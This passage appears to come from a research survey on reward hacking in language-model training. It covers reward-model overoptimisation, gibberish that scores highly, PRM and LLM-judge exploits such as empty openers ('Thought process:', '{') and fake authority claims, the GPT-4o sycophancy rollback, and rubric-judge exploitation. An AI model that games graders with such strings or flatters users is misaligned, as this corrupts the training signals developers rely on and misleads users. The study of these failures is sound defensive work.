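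In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n before it peaked, and its peak was somewhat higher. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be excessive for another. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which matters a great deal in reinforcement learning because the KL divergence at the peak depends exponentially on β. In the example, lowering β from 0.12 to 0.10 moves the peak from d = 7.4 to d = 13.5 and raises the gain from 0.89 to 1.35. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size.

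Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Each extra proxy point then raises the gold score, on average, by the gold score's variance divided by the proxy's variance. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, that is three quarters of a point. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which the relation between the two scores no longer holds.

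The experiment treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it cannot capture any difference between what annotators choose and what people actually want. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share errors. Both limitations would tend to make the measured harm smaller than the real harm.

### What later work confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. In place of the gold score, it used GPT-4's judgement of whether a response beat a human-written answer. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Overoptimisation evidently still occurs without a separate reward model, since the policy learns from the same limited set of choices. Smaller policies, and those that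 had to stay closer to the starting model, relied more on length. Correcting for length did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the features involved.

Gao and colleagues had found no tidy rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of the possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can gain more than

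σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term in the braces is 5.3. The ceiling then rises with K up to 5.3 and stays at 3.26σ however much further the policy moves. This accounts for the rise with √K and for its end. It doesn't account for a fall, because a ceiling only limits what the best method could achieve.

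The researchers tested the effect of the amount of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a straight line in √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 57.1% for a line in M itself. A line in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish sharply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random error to change a third of the labels.

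Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written, up to 8,192 for each prompt, and did not train any policy. Their experiments therefore confirm that a reward model contains a limited amount of useful information, but provide less evidence about how quickly reinforcement learning uses it up.

### High-scoring gibberish

The curves show averages, so they don't reveal how wrong a reward model can be about a single text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They mainly targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models.

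The researchers trained an attacking language model with GRPO, using the target's score as the reward, but scrambled the attacker's text before the target read it. A language model writes by choosing numbered tokens, and its vocabulary assigns a piece of text to each number. In one version of the attack, the researchers decoded the attacker's token numbers with the target's vocabulary, which was different. In the other, they shuffled the vocabulary once at random and kept that order throughout. Both methods turned the attacker's fluent English into nonsense, and training changed which nonsense the target received.

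| Text | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack with mismatched vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attack with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

The scores come from 100 prompts, and the attacks used eight responses per prompt. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The winning response consisted of fragments in several languages and programming terms such as "BrowserAnimationModule", repeated many times. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A second Skywork reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, failed in much the same way.

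The target gave random tokens low scores and gave shuffled text from the untrained attacker even lower ones, with a mean of −18.15. It therefore did not overrate unfamiliar text in general, and finding the text it did overrate took optimisation.

Ordinary training is unlikely to find these texts, because nothing scrambles the policy's output. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples, and a policy that starts out writing fluent English almost never samples this kind of nonsense. If such a string had ten tokens and the policy had a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing each one in its place, the whole string would appear about once in 10³⁰ rollouts. A large training run has a few million. The attack also ran without a KL penalty.

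A policy could still reach strange text gradually if every step towards it raised the reward. The only measurement that bears on this suggests that partial versions of such text would receive little reward. When Zhang and colleagues cut short the responses from the mismatched-vocabulary attack, even the first 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's average. The last 256 tokens raised the mean score from about 7 to over 30. Shorter or more natural strings that score highly may exist, but this search did not look for them. The attack shows that a high benchmark rank doesn't limit how bad a reward model's worst errors can be, but not that a policy will reach those errors.

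### Polished answers with a planted flaw

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested errors closer to what a policy might write. Their paper *HARVE* introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of responses, one sound and one with a specific flaw. The flaws follow 13 patterns in five groups: fake or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, excessive agreement with the user, answers to a slightly different question, and polished style that hides mistakes.

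For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to include one flaw while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the results. The flawed answers were on average 1% longer than the good ones, so a bias towards length can't explain failures on these pairs. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

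The researchers scored 967 of the pairs with eight open reward models. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the sound response got the higher score; random guessing would get 50%. "Hedge stripping" means that the flawed response omits caveats that the sound one includes.

| Reward model | All patterns | Hedge stripping | Weakest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6B | 67.5 | 71.4 | 33.9 |
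| InternLM2, 1.8B | 70.0 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3B | 74.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3B | 82.8 | 75.7 | 65.7 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 71.0 | 57.1 | 43.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8B | 84.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8B | 71.8 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 79.9 | 77.1 | 61.4 |

The averages hide the weaknesses that matter most in training. GRM-Llama-3.2 scored the sound response higher in every pair for one reasoning pattern, but in nearly four out of five hedge-stripping pairs it scored the overconfident response at least as high. A policy trained on it could raise its reward simply by dropping caveats. Six of the eight models did better than chance on the hedge-stripping pairs, so this weakness is not universal. Size offered limited protection, as the largest model scored lower overall than a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters.

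GPT-5-mini wrote the flaws in these pairs on request, and nobody has trained policies on the eight reward models to see which flaws the policies learn. The pairs do use ordinary language, so a policy could sample similar text from the start of training. Liu and colleagues then edited the reward heads to make them less sensitive to the flaws.

### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a worked solution, given the question and the earlier steps. Developers hoped these scores would show the policy where its reasoning went wrong, but most training algorithms still need one number for the whole response. The rule for combining the step scores depends on what the reward model learned to predict. Skywork's process reward models estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last step's score is used as the total. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM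 is meant to detect the first error, so the lowest step score is used instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the total is 0.8 under Skywork's rule and 0.4 under Qwen's.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Reward Under Attack*, first by editing existing solutions. Rephrasing a solution or making it wordier should barely affect its score, and these edits moved the average score of either 7-billion-parameter model by no more than 0.03. But inserting a false assumption lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for Qwen's. Deleting the question lowered Skywork's score by 0.20 and Qwen's by 0.07, so much of both models' scores did not depend on the problem the solution was meant to solve.

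Next, they searched for a sequence of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions, and tested it on eight solutions not used in the search. The sequence raised the mean score given by the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924, but raised the larger Skywork model's only from 0.320 to 0.377. The mean score given by Qwen's model fell from 0.287 to 0.245. On this evidence, Qwen's model looked the safest to train on.

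The researchers then used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The only reward came from a process reward model. With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with a single sentence saying it would now solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect.

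The attack and the training run probably had different results because the attack only added tokens to a flawed solution, whose worst step still kept the minimum score low, while the policy could leave out the solution. A reward model that resists a deliberate attack may therefore still be hacked in training, and a successful attack doesn't prove that a policy will learn to exploit the same weakness.

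With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy's responses to the 2025 AIME problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The mean reward was 0.246 for the starting policy's responses and 0.641 for the trained policy's. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's mean to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain.

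Gupta, Joshi and others cite the 43% figure as evidence that process reward models respond to surface form. The figure doesn't measure how much of the gain was reward hacking. Accuracy stayed close to zero, so little of the gain, including the 57% that survived one round of rewording, can have been progress towards correct answers. That 57% may come from exploits that don't depend on wording, such as the number of steps or the appearance of a complete argument. The comparison also lacks rephrased responses from the starting policy, so some of the 43% could be a drop in score that rephrasing causes generally. The earlier edits suggest that this drop is small, but those tests used the larger Skywork model.

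The choice of task made exploitation more likely. A policy this small solves hardly any AIME problems, so its groups of rollouts contained few correct solutions to reinforce. A stronger policy, or one trained on easier problems, might have learned some real skill as well. But Gupta and Joshi describe a similar failure in the VeriGate study, where a policy collapsed when a process reward model scored its whole answers.

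Other process reward models also have weaknesses. *EST-PRM* (2026) compared five models on 4,687 chains of reasoning, using changes that should not affect the score. Math-Shepherd and Skywork's model reacted most to changes of position, while Qwen's and DeepSeek's reacted most to inflating the number of steps. The models that were most accurate on natural solutions were not necessarily the most robust. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) offer a likely reason in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, observing that fixed training data prepares these models poorly for new kinds of error, which reinforcement learning keeps producing.

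### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known failure of preference-based rewards in a public product was an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

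In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, reports that the company's offline evaluations missed the problem before the release and that nobody had told the human testers to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic, responded well to it.

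Anything beyond this is inference. Plausibly, users gave more thumbs-up ratings to agreeable answers and training amplified the tendency, much as it amplifies a preference for length. But these accounts include no reward curves and no training run without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the ratings rather than the rest of the update.

It is also unclear whether any network made a scoring error. If users preferred flattery in the moment, a reward model could have predicted their ratings perfectly and still have trained the policy to flatter them. The mistake would then be using ratings to measure what is good for users, a kind of error that Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiments leave out. This would also explain the good results in the A/B tests, which relied on the same users' immediate reactions.

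## LLM judges that compare an answer with a reference

A judge that has the reference answer only has to decide whether a response reaches that answer, not predict what people will like. Its input is the question, the reference answer and all or part of the response, and its yes or no output becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

Using an LLM to compare an answer with a reference looks safe because comparing two answers is usually easier than solving a problem, and LLM judges do it well in tests. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 500 responses with the majority verdict of five human annotators and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. On VerifyBench, a public test for such judges, the same model was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a rule-based checker.

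The 500 responses came from a model that was answering the questions normally, so the test is weak evidence of how judges treat responses that contain no answer. Many judges accept such responses, although they should be the easiest to reject and the researchers' prompt told the judge to output "NO" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous.

### The collapse into empty openers

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem when a training run failed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with four rollouts per question and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model surged, despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

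The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94.26% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing else. Another 3% of the responses were "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and most of the rest were similar. The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses.

Giving up on the questions earned more reward than answering them. A policy that solves, say, 60% of its questions earns an average reward of about 0.6 from an accurate judge, while a two-word response that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns 0.9. The policy learned to give up within a run of only about 120,000 rollouts.

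### False-positive rates by judge and dataset

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by submitting ten empty responses to a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The table gives each judge's average acceptance rate over the ten responses, as a percentage. The last column gives the highest rate for any one response on any dataset.

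| Judge | Multi-subject exams | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
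| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 23.4 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| Su and colleagues' judge | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Developers fine-tuned the last three judges to check answers. These judges did better than the large open models, but the averages understate how vulnerable some of them are. General-Verifier accepted 14.7% of the empty responses to AIME problems on average, but it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0% of the time. A policy can exploit a judge with a single string that works, so the highest acceptance rate is a better measure of the risk in training than the average.

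Blocking the ten strings would not solve the problem. The researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to the English openers and tried a few on GPT-4o, which accepted "Let's do this step by step." on 50.0% of GSM8K problems and "Solution:" on 36.6%.

The rates also depend on the prompt. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tried the same ten strings on Omni-Judge and found that the share of prompts on which at least one string worked was no higher than 0.34% in any dataset. Zhao and colleagues had found that a single blank space worked on 49.4% of MATH problems. The two teams used different test procedures, and a false-positive rate measured with one prompt is evidently a poor predictor of the same judge's rate with another.

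All these judges are now old. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models date from 2024, the GPT-4o and o1 results come from a January 2025 version of OpenAI's interface, and the Claude model is from May 2025. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. That model accepted "Thought process:" 3.2% of the time and a fake system notice 0.6% of the time, but it accepted a single opening brace, "{", 84.7% of the time. A developer who tested it only with "Thought process:", the best-known opener, would have thought it fairly safe.

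### Judge size, written reasoning and the question

Larger judges are not reliably safer. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest model had the lowest false-positive rate, but its agreement with human verdicts was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.10. False positives rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The researchers therefore recommend medium-sized judges.

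That advice may not carry over to other set-ups. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted bare symbols such as "{" only 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In the paper's accuracy tests, the prompt for off-the-shelf judges omitted the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers. If the bare-symbol test also used that prompt, it could explain much of the difference.

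Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of omitting the question. They also had the judge write out its reasoning before each verdict (chain-of-thought grading) and took the majority of five verdicts. The table gives average false-positive rates in percent.

| Dataset | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and voting | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and voting | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
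| Multi-subject exams | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge on general questions but made the smaller one worse on every dataset. The researchers introduced both changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Voting can only be expected to remove errors that vary between attempts, and it strengthens whichever verdict the judge already favours. If a judge accepts an empty response with a probability of 0.9 on each independent attempt, a majority of five accepts it 99.1% of the time. If the probability is 0.1, the majority accepts it 0.9% of the time.

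Removing the question worked much better, especially in mathematics. But some answers match the reference only in the context of the question. For example, "45" matches "π/4" only if the question asks for an angle in degrees. Zhao and colleagues report false positives for this change but not how many correct answers the judge rejected, and they advise caution outside mathematics.

### A more accurate verifier that the policy hacked

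Huang and colleagues trained a judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to make fewer mistakes. They had it grade responses many times and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its gradings that agreed with GPT-4o's. In tests, its precision (the share of accepted responses that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct responses that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

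They then trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO, using the verifier as part of the reward. A rule-based program checked each response first, and the verifier checked only those that the program had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions as an independent estimate of the true reward. GPT-4o's grades had agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.93).

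For about 450 training steps, the verifier's reward and GPT-4o's stayed close. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with either a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish. The rewards diverged after roughly 3.7 million rollouts (1,024 questions per batch, eight rollouts per question), so a shorter run would not have revealed the problem.

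The same thing happened on two other training sets. The table shows test accuracy in percent. The first two rows give the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third gives the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training data | Step at which the rewards diverged | Rule program alone | With the fine-tuned verifier | With General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
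| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | about 450 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | about 400 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | about 200 | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate how far the hacked policies eventually fell. On the science questions, the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored slightly below its starting model, which scored 36.4%.

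The verifier's test scores did not predict any of this. Before fine-tuning, the model had lower precision and recall, but in the DeepScaleR run its reward stayed close to GPT-4o's and the policy reached 57.3%. Fine-tuning made the verifier better at grading real attempts, but also easier for a policy to exploit with outputs that were not real attempts.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar result from a run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored responses from 1 to 5 and could see the true answer to each GSM8K problem. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while the policy's test accuracy peaked early. The policy had begun to add superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags to its responses.

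### Generative and discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues distinguish generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, from discriminative ones, which output the verdict directly. They suspected that the written reasoning gives a policy more to manipulate. They suggest that training a model only to separate right from wrong answers teaches it to ignore irrelevant features of the text.

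They tested both kinds on 471 problems with 13 types of fake answer. These included empty symbols, 1,000 random characters, claims of authority ("As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct") and explanations with no content ("I verified this by checking step by step"). The table shows the percentage of fake answers that succeeded.

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Claimed authority | Empty explanation | Average of 13 types |
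|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4 | 5.5 | 20.8 | 77.9 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 25.5 | 12.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 27.6 | 18.8 |
| General-Verifier | 5.9 | 18.1 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| xVerify-3B (discriminative) | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |

These probes revealed weaknesses that the accuracy tests had missed, but they predicted the training results poorly. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted empty symbols almost as often as it did afterwards, and it accepted gibberish twice as often. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model. That explanation fits poorly with the other run, in which a policy that started from the same weights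 exploited very similar errors, so chance is at least as likely.

As a control, the researchers repeated the DeepScaleR run with xVerify-3B. The verifier's reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's at every reported checkpoint up to step 550, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.9% to 21.7%. The run stayed healthy for about 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

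This single run does not establish that discriminative verifiers are safer as a class, since the original generative model also got through its run without being hacked. Both discriminative verifiers in the probes belong to the xVerify family, so their training data could account for their robustness. Giving a direct verdict is also not enough to protect a judge that has not been trained for the task. LLaMA3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered only "YES" or "NO", without written reasoning, and on average accepted more than half of the empty responses in Zhao and colleagues' main tests.

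### How often a training run collapses

A single run can't show whether a collapse was likely or just bad luck. Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, because they repeated their training ten times with different random seeds. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Each run used GRPO on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps and produced 8,000 rollouts.

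The researchers counted a run as collapsed if the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong responses. Five of the ten runs on MATH collapsed, as did three of the ten on GSM8K. The MATH runs averaged 655 false positives, but half had fewer than about 170. According to Gupta and Joshi, the collapses were locked in within about 170 steps, or about 2,700 rollouts.

Empty responses made up 88% of the false positives in the 20 runs. In others, the policy repeated "Assistant" or wrote "You are a helpful assistant", phrases from the standard formatting of chat prompts. No run collapsed when the researchers used a version of the judge retrained to reject such responses.

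The policy's weakness probably made the collapses more likely. It answered only about 15% of its problems correctly, so genuine attempts received little reward. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the same judge produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, too few in each run to count as a collapse.

The choice of judge mattered even more. When General-Verifier supplied the reward, all five runs collapsed, although it had accepted less than 4% of the adversarial strings in the researchers' own tests. The policy exploited it by writing solutions that stopped before reaching an answer. The same verifier had improved results on all three datasets in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but there the policy was larger and the verifier judged only responses that a rule-based program had already rejected. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

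If half of all runs in a set-up collapse, a researcher who does a single run has an even chance of seeing nothing wrong. This applies to the xVerify control run and every other single run that appeared safe.

### Possible reasons for accepting an empty response

No study has established why a judge that is given the correct answer would accept a blank one. Published results allow rough tests of several plausible explanations.

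Zhao and colleagues conjecture that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own answer instead of the response. The researchers sometimes saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this. This would explain why removing the question helps so much, since the judge then has nothing to solve.

Their results for Qwen2.5-7B with written reasoning are also close to what we would expect if the judge checked its own solutions against the reference. The judge accepted 87.6% of empty responses on GSM8K, 51.6% on MATH and 4.2% on AIME. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the base version of the same model solved 88.2% of GSM8K problems, 64.6% of a sample from MATH and 0.3% of the 2024 AIME problems.

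Self-solving can be only part of the explanation. LLaMA3-70B, judging without written reasoning, accepted a larger share of empty responses on AIME (89.1%) than on the far easier GSM8K (83.4%). Qwen2.5-72B accepted 50.1% of empty responses on NaturalReasoning even when it could not see the question.

Solving the problem is not harmful in itself either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that have no reference answer. Such a judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when its prompt told it to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before grading. Solving the problem helps if the judge then compares its answer with the response. In Zhao and colleagues' account, the judge fails because it leaves the response out of the comparison.

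A second possibility is that the judge fills in the missing answer. The evidence for this is more direct, because Huang and colleagues published their hacked verifier's reasoning. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy's answer was "{". The verifier gave the policy's answer as "{0.3}", a set containing one number, and judged it equivalent to 0.3. Li and colleagues also report that General-Verifier generated answers for unfinished solutions and then marked them correct.

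If judges are fooled because they fill in a missing answer themselves, an adversarial string should work less well when the response already contains a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found this pattern. When their strings replaced the whole response, they fooled general-purpose judges on more than 90% of prompts in most tests. When the strings were added to the end of a wrong solution, the rate was at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. But this explanation doesn't account for why gibberish works. In the published example, the verifier copied out the random characters and declared them equivalent to 2039191 without supplying an answer of its own. A judge's written reasoning also may not show what determined its verdict.

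The layout of the prompt may also contribute, though this is conjecture. In Zhao and colleagues' template, the reference answer comes straight after the response. If the response is blank or ends in a colon, the judge may read the reference as the response's conclusion. Almost all the strings that still fooled one retrained judge on the multi-subject questions imitated the heading that introduces the reference answer, which supports this explanation. But removing the question reduced Qwen2.5-72B's false positives on GSM8K to zero, although the response and the reference were still next to each other.

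Whatever causes these false positives, they are not inherent in comparing answers. Su and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on 160,000 graded responses, without targeting empty ones. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned judge had an average false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning had the opposite effect, so the effect seems to depend on the training examples.

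## LLM judges that score open-ended answers against a rubric

Many requests to language models have no reference answer for a judge to compare with. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which open-ended requests, such as those for stories, advice and explanations, made up 56.4% of real use. For these requests, the judge can instead check a response against a rubric's weighted criteria.

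### From verdicts to a reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study by researchers at the company Scale AI, gives this formula for the reward:

R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the response and 0 otherwise. The sum Σ₊ covers criteria with positive weights, which describe what a response should do. The sum Σ₋ covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, so a response earns these points by avoiding the fault. The reward always lies between 0 and 1.

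HealthBench is a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one conversation, the user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces three of the criteria for this prompt, and the table applies them to two invented responses.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture | +9 | Met | Met |
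| Limits texting and encourages phone calls instead | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Fails to advise seeing a professional if certain symptoms appear or worsen | −5 | Not met | Met |
| Reward | | (9 + 0 + 5)/20 = 0.70 | (9 + 6 + 0)/20 = 0.75 |

Response B never tells the user when to see a doctor, but it scores higher because the rubric gives one point less for that warning than for the advice about phone calls. A policy trained on this rubric would learn to prioritize the advice about phone calls over the warning.

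*OPD Before RL* uses a different formula, which subtracts the weight of each fault and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. It gives the two responses scores of 0.60 and 0.67, and its scores can be negative. Both formulas produce the same standard GRPO advantages, because all rollouts in a group share a rubric and their scores under the two formulas differ only by a constant shift and scale factor.

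Three of the Scale AI researchers had earlier co-written *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which applied the method to medicine and science. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also lists creative writing, instruction following and deep research among the method's uses. Companies are involved in the research, with Meta staff contributing to *OPD Before RL* and Microsoft Research staff to *Rubric Curriculum RL*.

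### A weak judge and a strong judge

Scale AI's researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics had only positive weights and came from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated automatically from reference responses. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but much more expensive to run. A panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were never used as rewards.

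To estimate how much of the rising reward came from judge errors, the researchers checked 300 test prompts every 25 training steps for new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. Credits that only one or two of the models rejected don't count as errors, so the rate is a cautious estimate.

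| Training judge and subject | Agreement with panel before training | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

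The third column gives wrong credits as a share of all verdicts, which makes GPT-4o-mini look more reliable than it was. The panel scored the untrained policy at 0.25 on medical prompts. If the policy's responses met a quarter of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have given correct credit in about 18% of its verdicts and wrong credit in 10%. More than a third of its credits would then have been wrong before training began, which is close to the exploitation rate at the first checkpoint.

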